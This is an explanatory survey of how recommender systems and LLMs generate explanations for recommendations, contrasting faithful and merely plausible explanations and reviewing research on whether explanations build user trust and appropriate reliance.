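# Explanations and user trust in recommender systems and other deployed AI

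## What recommendation explanations are and what trust means

Online shops, streaming services and AI shopping assistants recommend products, films and songs, often with a reason attached. A shop that suggests a four-person tent, for example, could print "Because you bought two sleeping bags" or "Customers like you bought this tent" beside the picture. It could also use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can write explanations and hold a conversation, to write a message for that customer: "This tent sleeps four and stands up to heavy rain, so it should suit the family trips you have been shopping for." All three are explanations in the broad sense of any message given to a user as the reason for a recommendation or decision.

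Companies and researchers often expect users to trust a recommendation more when it comes with an explanation. Whether users do is a separate question from whether the system deserves the extra trust. The two questions are easy to confuse because "trust" and "explanation" each have several meanings.

The tent suggestion comes from a recommender system, which picks or ranks items for a person using data about that person, other users and the items. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on the ratings or behaviour of people with similar tastes. These data can give a false picture of a person's interests. In *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) give the example of a customer who buys a present for someone else, which the system then treats as evidence of the customer's own interests.

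A recommender leaves the choice to the user, so a shopper who is shown a tent can ignore it. When a system scores loan applications, the score helps determine whether an applicant gets the money, and the applicant cannot opt out of it. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017) describes a range of systems, from recommenders that support a user's decision to programs that set prices on their own. What people want from an explanation differs across such systems. A shopper wants to know whether to take the advice, while a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what would change the decision.

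A loan officer who sees the score and makes the final decision is closer to the shopper's position, since both are taking advice. Experiments on professionals' decisions are therefore somewhat relevant to shopping. The comparison is imperfect because a borrower eventually repays or defaults, but no similar outcome shows whether a shopper's taste in tents is right.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

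A customer who orders the tent risks a loss, perhaps of the purchase price and a dry night's sleep. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. Trust is therefore only needed when something is at stake. It also takes more than predictability. Employees can predict that a certain manager will always punish the bearer of bad news, and so they keep bad news to themselves. Applied to software, trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain.

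A system's trustworthiness is how fit it actually is for people to depend on, whatever they believe about it. People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants, as *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) showed with cases from industry and transport. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, however, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the match between trust and a system's real capability "calibration". Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

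Reliance is behaviour, such as when the customer buys the tent on the system's advice. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to action. Other factors, such as time pressure, workload and the effort of using the system, also affect what people do. A customer may trust the suggestion but not buy the tent because it is too expensive, or doubt the suggestion but buy the tent anyway because the trip is tomorrow. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisors, also distinguishes trust, as a willingness to accept vulnerability, from acting on advice. It cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system.

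Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that a good overall result does not show that reliance is appropriate. For example, a user who always follows a system that is right nine times in ten will score 90%, but has not shown any ability to tell good advice from bad.

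Counting how often people agree with a system, or asking how much they trust it, therefore doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Yet few studies measure this objectively. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results covering 2018 to 2025 and found only 22 papers that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Twenty of those papers tested novices.

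### The three beliefs that e-commerce research counts as trust

Researchers who study online shopping usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Trust and TAM for Online Recommendation Agents* (Wang and Benbasat, 2004) defines trust in a shopping recommender as belief in its competence, benevolence and integrity. Competence means the system has the skill and knowledge to do its job. Benevolence means it cares about the user and acts in the user's interest. Integrity means it keeps to principles the user accepts, such as honesty.

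Wang and Benbasat had 120 students use a program that recommended digital cameras, first to choose a camera for a friend and then one for a relative. The students then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with statements about the program's competence, benevolence and integrity. One statement for each was that the program "has good knowledge about digital cameras", "puts my interest first" and "provides unbiased product recommendations", respectively.

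The average scores were 5.55 for competence, 6.18 for benevolence and 6.04 for integrity. The students were a little surer of the program's good intentions than of its expertise, although the two tasks can have given them little evidence about its intentions. The beliefs also varied somewhat independently, with a correlation of only 0.34 between competence and integrity (1 would be a perfect correlation). Students who thought the program competent or benevolent were more willing to use it (correlations of 0.48 and 0.46). Belief in its integrity was much more weakly correlated with willingness to use it (0.21).

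The three beliefs closely match ability, benevolence and integrity in the model of Mayer and colleagues. That model treats them as grounds for trust, which also depends on how trusting a person is in general, whereas Wang and Benbasat treat the beliefs as trust itself. Their later study, *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce* (2007), tested how explanations affect each of the same three beliefs. When a study in this tradition reports that an explanation "increased trust", it means that participants scored higher on questions like these. The scores are only indirectly related to purchases, and they don't show whether the system deserved the trust.

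Benevolence is the part of trust that is awkward to apply to a recommender. Mayer and colleagues defined it as a wish to do good to the other person "aside from an egocentric profit motive", and they had people in mind. A recommender has no wishes, and the shop that runs it makes money from sales. Wang and Benbasat addressed the lack of wishes by citing earlier experiments in which people applied social rules to computers, even when they knew the technology well. They saw the profit motive as the reason trust matters here at all, because users may wonder whether the program serves the customer or a merchant or manufacturer.

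### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged natural language processing researchers to distinguish the two, because many papers used evidence of one to claim the other.

If collaborative filtering chose the tent because many people with similar purchases bought it, and the program never took account of how it copes with rain, then the LLM's sentence about heavy rain is plausible but unfaithful. The sentence may still be true and may help the customer decide. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, make the same point with a film. "It is a funny comedy" can be useful to a viewer even if the system picked the film by comparing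 viewers' ratings.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. If a customer who hates camping bought two sleeping bags as a wedding present, "Because you bought two sleeping bags" will strike them as absurd. It still accurately describes what the software did, and it is valuable because it lets the customer see the mistake. Other faithful explanations convince nobody because they contain nothing a shopper can use. Zhang and Chen (2020) remark in *Explainable Recommendation* that a shop can hardly tell people it recommends an item only because the item got a higher prediction score, though for many modern systems that is close to the truth.

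A message's wording does not show which kind of explanation it is. "Customers like you bought this tent" could describe collaborative filtering, or it could be a post-hoc explanation, which a separate process produces after the recommender has finished. Jannach and colleagues describe one such technique, in which a program searches purchase records for a "customers who bought" pattern and attaches it to an item that a different method selected. Customers cannot tell the two cases apart, so researchers cannot find out by asking them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

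An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had no connection with how the program reached its answers.

They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies and so loses something, and in practice it needs to be faithful enough for its use. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

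### Seven aims, and why they conflict

Explanations serve several purposes, and Tintarev and Masthoff sorted them into seven. The messages in the last column below are invented.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | A message about the tent that might serve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "We compare your purchases with those of other customers." |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "Because you bought two sleeping bags. Were they a gift?" |
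| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "Customers kept nine in ten of the tents we suggested." |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Keeps out heavy rain, but weighs 9 kg." |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "4,000 families gave this tent five stars." |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Like the tent you viewed yesterday, but cheaper." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | "Room for everyone, and the dog." |

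Persuasiveness and effectiveness are the pair most likely to conflict in a shop. A persuasive explanation makes the customer more likely to accept the item, while an effective one helps the customer judge its real value. An explanation can do both when the tent is a good choice that the customer underrates, but the two aims conflict when the tent is a poor choice.

Tintarev and Masthoff measure effectiveness with a method from Bilgic and Mooney (2005). A person rates an item from the explanation alone, tries the item, and rates it again. The researcher subtracts the second rating from the first, and the ideal difference is zero. If a customer gives the tent five stars after reading the explanation and three after a wet weekend, the difference is +2, which means the explanation made the tent seem better than the customer found it.

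Jannach and colleagues summarise a 2014 experiment in which Gedikli and colleagues used a version of this test to compare ten types of explanation for film recommendations. The 105 participants saw a film's full details and trailer instead of the whole film. Clouds of keywords about a film's content did very well, with differences close to zero, but people took significantly longer to use them. A plain count of how many other users had given the film four stars or more led people to overrate the films most. Persuasion and effectiveness conflict here partly because the experiment measured both by the same difference. The extra time people needed for the keyword clouds is a separate finding.

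Other aims conflict in less obvious ways. In their own four studies, of films and cameras, Tintarev and Masthoff found that descriptions fitted to each person's interests made people worse at judging items, though people may have liked them better. They had expected these descriptions to help. Transparency can also reduce trust if customers see how the system works and think little of it.

The aim of trust is defined as increasing users' confidence in the system, whether or not the system deserves it. An explanation that makes people trust a bad recommender therefore fully achieves this aim.

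Designers have often not stated the aim of their explanations. Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies of explanations in advice-giving software and had to infer the purpose of most of them from the text. Jannach and colleagues later counted only seven of these papers that focused on letting users correct the system.

### From expert systems to language models

The hope that explanations would build trust predates online shopping. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules supplied by specialists. A doctor could ask why MYCIN requested a piece of information or how it reached a conclusion, and it displayed the relevant rules. These explanations were close to faithful by construction because they came from the same steps as the advice.

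The explanations were often not very plausible. Nunes and Jannach report that people without technical training had trouble following the chains of rules, so in many cases the explanations only helped developers find faults. Buchanan and Shortliffe, who worked on MYCIN, had already listed acceptance and persuasion as goals of explanation, along with debugging and education.

Collaborative filtering brought shorter explanations. Zhang and Chen trace it back to GroupLens, a 1994 system that predicted how a reader would rate a news message from the ratings of similar readers. Their history continues to the version Amazon described in 2003, which compares items instead of people. GroupLens's predictions can be explained as "people similar to you loved this," and Amazon's as "this resembles something you loved." In 2000, Herlocker and colleagues studied how to explain predictions from collaborative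 filtering to users of the film site MovieLens. In the late 2000s, more accurate methods became dominant. They represent people and items by numbers with no evident meaning, so their predictions are harder to put into words.

LLMs have made it easy to produce fluent, personalized reasons for recommendations. In October 2025 Amazon introduced Help Me Decide, a button for shoppers who have looked at several similar products. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Launches New AI Shopping Tool in US for the Indecisive* (2025), it uses LLMs to match a shopper's purchase history with product descriptions and reviews, then recommends a single product. Engadget's *Amazon calls on AI once again* relays an example in which a shopper who has looked at warm sleeping bags for adults and children, and at children's hiking boots, gets a recommendation for an all-season tent for four. The reason given draws on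 the tent's features, earlier purchases and customer reviews.

Amazon promises shoppers "clear explanations of why a product is right for you". It could keep that promise by describing a recommended tent well, without explaining why the software picked it. AI shopping advice already has a large audience. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that, by Amazon's count, its assistant Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year.

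## How explanations are produced

To tell where an explanation came from, an outsider has to know what data went into it and whether the recommender used the same data in the same way, because the wording does not show this. This is easiest to check for the oldest methods, where the explanation and the prediction share a few numbers.

### Neighbours' ratings

In collaborative filtering, researchers call the people whose tastes are most like the user's "neighbours". To find them, the program compares the user's past ratings with other people's and gives each person a similarity score. The score is often a correlation, where 1 means that two people's ratings rise and fall together. The program then takes the most similar people who have rated the item and computes:

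predicted rating = user's mean + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's mean)] ÷ Σ |similarity|

Σ means "add up over all the neighbours", and the upright bars mean "ignore any minus sign". Some people give almost everything five stars, so the formula uses the difference between each neighbour's rating of the item and that neighbour's own average.

Suppose that a customer called Ana gives 3 stars on average, and that her two neighbours, Ben and Carla, do too. Ben has a similarity of 0.9 to Ana and gave the tent 5 stars. Carla has a similarity of 0.3 and gave it 2. Ben's rating is 2 above his average and Carla's is 1 below hers, so the prediction for Ana is:

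3 + (0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1)) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 3 + 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 4.25

The shop can explain this prediction by showing Ana the neighbours' ratings, usually as a bar chart when there are many of them. The chart is faithful, since those ratings went into the prediction, but it is incomplete because it doesn't show that Ben's tastes are much closer to Ana's than Carla's are. The plain average of 5 and 2 is only 3.5, so Ana may wonder why the shop predicts 4.25.

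Ana has never met Ben, so his opinion is hard for her to weigh. Zhang and Chen describe social explanations as one response, in which the shop names friends who liked the item. The choice of friends can then fail to reflect the calculation that produced the recommendation. A 2014 algorithm by Beidou Wang and colleagues picks friends' names for their effect on the reader, though those friends may really have liked the item. It first predicts how persuasive each name would be, then picks the best set of names, allowing for how credible the explanation is and how long it takes to read.

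### The user's own past ratings

An influence explanation lists the user's past ratings that most affected a prediction. To measure a rating's influence, the program deletes it, runs the recommender again and reports the difference. Users can usually judge this kind of explanation more easily than one based on other people's tastes, because they know their own purchases better. Bilgic and Mooney included influence explanations, along with neighbour and keyword explanations, in the user study from which researchers took their test of effectiveness.

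Say Ana once gave a camping stove 5 stars. Ben loved the stove too, so deleting her rating makes the two of them look less alike, and their similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Her similarity to Carla rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Deleting a rating would also shift Ana's average, but holding it at 3 isolates the effect of the similarities:

3 + (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1)) ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) = 3 + 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.67

The influence of the stove is 4.25 − 3.67, or about 0.58 stars. After repeating this for each of Ana's ratings, the shop could print "Your rating of the camping stove raised our prediction for this tent by about 0.6 stars."

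That figure is correct for removing one rating alone, but it can mislead when ratings overlap. If Ana also rated a lantern that Ben loved, either rating may be enough for the system to treat her as similar to him. Deleting only one would then change little, so both would seem unimportant even though together they determined the outcome.

The other limit is computing time. Recomputing a few similarities is quick, but many recommenders learn from millions of ratings in one long training run, and properly removing a rating means training again. Zhang and Chen describe a 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues that traces each prediction back to the training data. It estimates the effect of removing a rating without retraining, so its influence scores are approximate.

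### Keywords and named features

Keyword explanations, unlike the previous two kinds, give Ana information about the tent itself. They suit recommenders that work from item descriptions. One common recommender of this type uses naive Bayes, a method that measures how often each word occurs in descriptions of things Ana liked and of things she disliked. It then scores the word by multiplying the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies by the number of times the word appears in the new item's description.

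If "waterproof" makes up 4% of the words in the descriptions a user liked and 1% in those she disliked, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. Two appearances in a tent's description therefore add 2.77 to the tent's score. If "heavy" is half as common in the descriptions she liked as in the others, one appearance subtracts 0.69. The recommender ranks the tent by the sum of these word scores, and the explanation lists the highest-scoring words. "Recommended because you like: waterproof" is therefore faithful, but it leaves out "heavy", which lowered the tent's score.

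Sellers write most descriptions, while reviews record what buyers cared about and how the product performed. In *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (2014), Zhang and colleagues used reviews to build an explainable version of a latent factor model, which they later tested on live users. Latent factor models were accurate and had become dominant in the late 2000s. Such a model gives every user and item a short list of numbers, then predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If Ana's list is (1.2, 0.5) and the tent's is (3, 1), the predicted rating is 1.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.1. Training picks whatever numbers best reproduce past ratings, so nobody knows what Ana's 1.2 stands for.

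The explicit factor model ties some of these numbers to named product features. Zhang's thesis, *Explainable Recommendation: Theory and Applications* (2017), describes a program that first extracts features and opinions from reviews. If a review calls a phone's design lovely and its battery life short, the program records design as +1 and battery life as −1. It scores words such as "high" by context, because high quality is good and high noise is bad, and it reverses the score after a "not".

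The program then builds two tables on the same five-point scale as the ratings. One holds each user's attention to each feature, based on the number of times, *t*, that the user has mentioned it:

attention = 1 + 4 × (2 ÷ (1 + e^(−*t*)) − 1)

One mention gives 2.85 and three give 4.62. The other table holds each item's quality on each feature, from the number of mentions, *k*, and their average sentiment, *s*:

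quality = 1 + 4 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k* × *s*))

Four mentions with an average sentiment of +0.5 give 4.52, and four with an average of −0.5 give 1.48. A feature nobody has mentioned gets a zero, which the model treats as a missing value to estimate.

Training fits both tables and the star ratings together, so the numbers that predict Ana's ratings must also reproduce what she and others wrote about waterproofing or weight. The model keeps some unnamed factors too, because reviewers do not write down all their reasons. To rank items for Ana, it takes the features it predicts she cares about most, multiplies her attention to each by the item's quality on that feature, and combines the sum with her predicted overall rating of the item.

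The program produces an explanation by filling in the template "You may be interested in [feature], and this product performs well on it." It chooses the feature on which the item has the highest predicted quality, out of those the user cares about most. If the item suits the user badly, the program uses a second template to warn that the product does poorly on a feature the user may care about.

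That rule can pick the wrong feature. Suppose Ana's attention is 5 for waterproofing and 3 for weight, and the tent's quality on those features is 4.0 and 4.5, respectively. Waterproofing adds 5 × 4.0 = 20 to the total and weight adds only 13.5, but the template names weight because its quality is higher. Weight did affect the ranking, but it was not the main reason for it. The unnamed factors never appear in a message.

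### Factors without names

Most latent factor models have no named features to use in explanations. The easiest alternative is a stock phrase such as "other users also bought this", which most shopping sites used at the time, according to Zhang's thesis.

Other methods start from the model's numbers. One finds the users whose numbers are most like Ana's and presents them as her neighbours, although the model did not predict her rating by comparing her with neighbours. Another links each factor to a topic that often comes up in reviews and describes the factor in that topic's words. Tao and colleagues, in *The FacT* (2019), objected that nobody knew how well such approximations matched the models they were supposed to explain. They instead built the factors with decision trees. Each tree sorts users or items by what reviews mention, and the path through the tree shows how a user's or item's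 numbers were produced.

A more general technique varies the inputs to a finished model without examining its internal workings. SHAP, a widely used version, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

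Suppose a model has two inputs, Ana's interest in family trips and the tent's size. It predicts a 0.5 chance that she will like the tent with neither input, 0.6 with her interest alone, 0.7 with the tent's size alone and 0.9 with both. Her interest adds 0.1 if it is included first and 0.2 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 0.15. The tent's size adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9. An influence explanation, which deletes one input at a time, would credit the inputs with 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to more than the whole rise.

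SHAP's output is a list of inputs and numbers, which few shoppers would want to read. The inputs also need names, because SHAP applied to Ana's 1.2 would show only how much an unnamed number mattered.

### Text from attributes and reviews

Large language models (LLMs) can put explanations into readable prose. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, divide recent systems into those where an LLM produces the recommendations itself and those where it assists a conventional recommender. They list readable justifications as a benefit of both kinds, and made-up content as a risk. The LLM's input mostly determines what its explanation can reveal about the recommendation.

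The simplest way to generate an explanation with an LLM is to give it the item's attributes, perhaps with the customer's purchase history. For example, a program might send the LLM a tent's specifications and a customer's recent orders and ask for a sentence that connects them. Checking that sentence against the specifications can catch false claims about the tent, but it can't show why the recommender ranked the tent above others, because the LLM never received that information. Even when the LLM is also the recommender, its explanation may be unfaithful, because it can write a fluent reason that played no part in its choice.

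Reviews are the second kind of input, and for years researchers trained explanation models to imitate them. A model such as PETER, published in 2021, learns from pairs of users and items to predict both the star rating and the text of the user's review. The predicted review serves as the explanation. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIRE* that this confuses a customer's opinion with the system's reasons. A reviewer describes how the stay or purchase went, without knowing how the recommender works.

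The resulting explanations are often generic. PETER wrote about a clean room for a hotel guest who had praised the choice of hot and cold dishes. Only 8% of its explanations for hotels on TripAdvisor were distinct sentences, compared with 98% of the real reviews. PRAG, a 2023 system that retrieves passages from existing reviews before it writes, reached 97% and gave more concrete details, such as a leaky shower. Those details come from other guests' experience rather than from the recommender.

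The usual measures of such text hid the problem. BLEU counts the word sequences that an explanation shares with the real review. In an example from Sani and colleagues, a review praises the sunset view from a rooftop bar, and a paraphrase about watching the sun go down from the top-floor lounge scores zero. The scrambled sentence "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I" scored 0.94 out of 1 on BERTScore, which compares meanings. Neither measure accounts for how the recommender reached its prediction.

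### Text from the recommender's own factors

FIRE, the system that Sani and colleagues built, gives the LLM the factors behind the prediction. It works in five steps:

1. An LLM reads past reviews and extracts what each user wanted and what each item offered. A clustering program groups similar phrases, so that "quick check-in" and "no queue at reception" could count as one feature.
2. For every user and item, the program counts how often each group appears in their reviews and adds up the star ratings that came with it.
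3. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses these totals to predict whether the user's opinion of the item will be positive, neutral or negative.
4. SHAP measures how much each input contributed to that prediction, and the program keeps at most five of the largest contributions.
5. The LLM receives the names of those features and the predicted opinion, with instructions to link a need of the user to a feature of the item in 20 to 30 words.

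One of Sani and colleagues' example sentences recommends a hotel for its well-equipped gym because exercise matters to the guest. SHAP's output is meaningful here because the recommender uses features that have names from the start.

Using explainable inputs barely reduces FIRE's accuracy compared with more complex systems. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, FIRE scored 0.73 for hotels on TripAdvisor, compared with 0.74 for the best competing systems. It scored 0.72 for films on Amazon, matching the best, and 0.65 for restaurants on Yelp, slightly ahead of the rest.

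The evidence on FIRE's explanations is weaker than its full name ("Faithful Interpretable Recommendation Explanations") suggests. Sani and colleagues had an LLM extract the user's need from each explanation and check whether it matched the need in the user's real review. FIRE matched in 56% of cases for hotels and 57% for films, against 46% and 48% for PRAG. For restaurants the two tied at 50%, and PRAG matched the item's features slightly more often, 29% to 26%. This comparison measures whether an explanation resembles what the user later wrote, not whether it matches the model's calculation. Eighteen people rated samples of the LLM's extraction and matching at 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5, so those steps were at least reasonable.

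FIRE's claim to faithfulness therefore rests on its design, but the design doesn't ensure that the LLM's final text is faithful. SHAP's list of factors is tied to the prediction, but the LLM has to turn that list into an explanation of how a hotel feature meets a user's need. Sometimes all the top factors concern the user rather than the hotel. Sometimes the factors have little to do with each other, and the LLM connects them anyway. One explanation presented an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms as a match for a guest who wanted convenient dining. The program also ranks factors by size and ignores their direction, so the LLM can be given a feature that counted against the hotel as material for a positive message.

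### Explanations that feed the prediction

RecPIE reverses the order by generating the explanation first and using it to make the prediction. Wang, Li and Chen built it to predict how people would rate places on Google Maps (*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, 2025). For each person and place, an LLM takes the places the person has visited and writes two short texts, one on why the person might like the new place and one on why they might not. A second program converts both texts into numbers. The recommender combines these with numbers representing the person, the place and the order of past visits to predict a rating.

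The training rewards the LLM for texts that lead to accurate predictions:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is off by a point scores 0.5. Training alternates between the LLM and the recommender, so each adapts to the other. Nobody has to supply correct explanations, which is useful because nobody knows the true reason a person liked a particular café.

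In one example, the person had visited a patisserie, several restaurants and a speciality tea shop, and the new place was Red Rock Coffee, an independent café. The text in favour described a taste for independent places with character. The text against described how the café might be too noisy for someone who liked polished surroundings. The recommender gave far more weight to the text in favour and predicted a rating of 4.83 stars. The person had given the café 5.

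Wang, Li and Chen compared RecPIE with 21 other systems. Its typical error was 3.3% lower than the best rival's, and it beat the strongest rivals even when trained on a quarter of the data. The gains were largest for people with unusual tastes. These results give companies a commercial reason to generate explanations, which usually don't make a recommender more accurate.

People also found the texts convincing. In a study, 566 participants each imagined having visited ten listed places, then chose the most informative of five explanations for visiting a new one. They chose RecPIE's explanation 61.5% of the time and PETER's, which came second, 16.6%. They chose the explanation from the same kind of LLM without any feedback from the recommender 9.1% of the time, so the training evidently improved the writing as well as the predictions. Because participants judged reasons for an imaginary visitor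 in three scenarios, the study tested how plausible the explanations were.

An explanation may not be fully faithful even if the recommender uses it as an input. The text does affect the prediction, which can't be said of most LLM-written explanations. But the recommender uses a numerical version of the text, and it may respond to patterns in those numbers that no reader would notice. The text is also only part of the input. On three other datasets, of hotels, restaurants and films, the two explanations together received 30–40% of the weight that the recommender spread over its inputs, and the rest went to unlabelled numbers.

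Wang, Li and Chen found signs of a connection between the explanations and the predicted ratings. Deleting a past visit that the explanation mentioned changed the predicted rating 1.71 times as much as deleting one it did not mention, compared with 1.49 times for the best competing method. They also state that rewarding accurate predictions does not theoretically guarantee faithful explanations.

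### How closely each method follows the recommender

The ratings below assume that a shop explains the same recommender that it uses to rank items. If a different model chose the item, a neighbour chart explains the choice no better than a stock phrase would.

| Method | Source of the explanation | Faithful to the recommender? | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours' ratings | Ratings in the prediction formula | By construction | The chart hides how much each neighbour counted |
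| Influence, recomputed | Predictions with and without one past rating | By construction | Ratings that overlap can all seem unimportant |
| Keywords | Word scores that the recommender adds up | By construction | The list leaves out words that counted against the item |
| Influence, estimated | Estimated effect of removing a rating from a trained model | Approximately | The estimate may differ from the result of retraining |
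| Explicit factor model | One named feature from the ranking calculation | Approximately | Another feature, or an unnamed factor, may have mattered more |
| FIRE | The largest SHAP contributions, worded by an LLM | Approximately | The LLM may connect factors that the model did not |
| Similar users or topics matched to unnamed factors | Resemblances to the model's numbers | No guarantee | The match with the model is unknown |
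| Stock phrases and purchase patterns | Sales or browsing records | No guarantee | The recommender may have used something else entirely |
| LLM text from attributes or reviews | Item descriptions, or what customers wrote | No guarantee | A true statement about the item may have played no part in its ranking |
| RecPIE | LLM text that the recommender takes as input | No guarantee | The recommender may not use the text as a reader would understand it |

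## Why explanations are expected to build trust

There are four main arguments for expecting explanations to raise trust. An explanation might let users check the advice, make the provider look competent and honest, or give users a way to correct the system. People might also trust advice more when it comes with any reason, even an empty one. These arguments could all be true, but they predict different effects on trust when the advice is bad.

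### Checking the evidence

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl argued in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000) that explanations let users check recommendations. They compared a recommender to a friend. Friends sometimes give bad advice, so when a suggestion seems doubtful, people ask for the reasons and judge whether they are good enough. Recommenders make mistakes too, because they have too few ratings or bad ones, or because their method doesn't suit the user. Users can't tell from a predicted rating alone which recommendations to doubt.

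In their example, a system strongly recommends a film to Jane, but she is suspicious, so she looks at the ratings of her five nearest neighbours. The two whose tastes are closest to hers disliked the film, and the other three liked it. She then finds that those three agree with her only about action films, and this film is a romance. The two who disliked it share her taste in romances, so she decides not to trust the recommendation.

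Herlocker and colleagues claimed four benefits for explanations. Users can decide how much confidence to place in a recommendation (justification) and add their own knowledge to the decision (user involvement). They also learn how the system works, and therefore its strengths and limits (education). Seeing those strengths and limits makes them more willing to accept the system as a decision aid (acceptance).

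Acceptance is the benefit closest to trust. The explanation made Jane reject the film, but it could still increase her trust in the whole system, if that differs from trust in a single recommendation. Someone who can spot bad suggestions takes less risk in following the rest, so her trust in the system should grow if most of its suggestions pass her checks and shrink if they don't. Herlocker and colleagues also tested explanations on MovieLens users, and their results were clearer for acceptance than for better choices.

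Users can check advice from its explanation only if the explanation includes evidence about whether the advice is right, and they read it and know enough to judge it. Jane needed to see how her neighbours had rated other films, and a chart of their ratings for this film would not have shown her that. But Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that people who can work out the answer themselves don't need the explanation.

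Herlocker and colleagues allowed explanations to cite evidence the recommender had not used. They distinguished white-box explanations, which follow the system's own steps, from black-box explanations, which justify a recommendation without describing the process. A black-box explanation might cite the system's track record, such as having been right for this user 80% of the time. It might also cite a film's genre or actors, even though MovieLens based its recommendations only on ratings.

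An explanation that does not reflect how the system chose an item can still help a user spot a bad suggestion. For example, a user might reject a film on learning that it is a romance. But the film's genre could not show her that the system had relied on the wrong neighbours, the users it treated as similar to her.

In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) compared explanations based on a recommender's model with explanations that were not. Their film recommender treats each person as a blend of "user types", each with its own predicted rating for every film. Suppose someone is 70% a type that would give a film 5 stars and 30% a type that would give it 3. Their predicted rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. An LLM wrote some explanations from these types and weights, and others from the films a person had rated highly. The model does not directly use those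 films when it recommends a new one.

The 326 participants generally liked every type of explanation, with only moderate differences between types. The instructions for both kinds were to leave out the mathematics, so even the model-based explanations gave readers little they could use to check the calculation.

### Judging the provider

Customers may draw conclusions about a seller from an explanation even if they never check it. A shop assistant who can say why a tent suits you seems to know about tents, and one who mentions that it is heavy seems honest. *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces* (Pu and Chen, 2006) applied this idea to recommenders. In the paper's model, the design of a system affects what users believe about its competence, reputation, integrity and benevolence. Those beliefs affect whether users intend to buy, come back, or spend less effort on choosing.

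Pu and Chen focused on competence. They designed a page that shows the best-matching laptop first and groups the others by how they differ from it, for example cheaper and faster but heavier. In their survey of 53 people, those who thought a recommender competent were more inclined to return to it. They did not necessarily intend to buy from the same website, because they also wanted to compare prices and cared about security, delivery and privacy. If explanations build trust in this way, they may bring people back without increasing sales much.

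The argument also predicts that a good explanation will improve particular beliefs and a poor one will damage them. There is some evidence for both. *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert, 2022) tested a recommender of maths exercises on 37 pupils aged 13 to 18. For one group, the system stated that an exercise matched their level, estimated how many attempts they would need, and showed a chart of how many their peers had needed. These pupils rated the system's competence higher than pupils who saw no explanation did. They also rated its benevolence higher, on questions adapted from Wang and Benbasat.

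Their combined trust score rose too, but that score included how transparent the system seemed, which an explanation should raise almost by definition. When the researchers asked pupils whether they trusted the recommendations, the groups did not differ significantly.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that poor explanations had the opposite effect. Their participants used a program that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated its accuracy. They seem to have treated the explanations as evidence of the program's competence.

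A good explanation is a reliable sign of a good recommender only if bad ones can't easily produce one. A shop assistant who doesn't know the products would struggle to explain a recommendation, but an LLM can write a fluent reason for buying anything in the catalogue. A well-written explanation is therefore now little evidence that the recommender is good.

### Correcting the system

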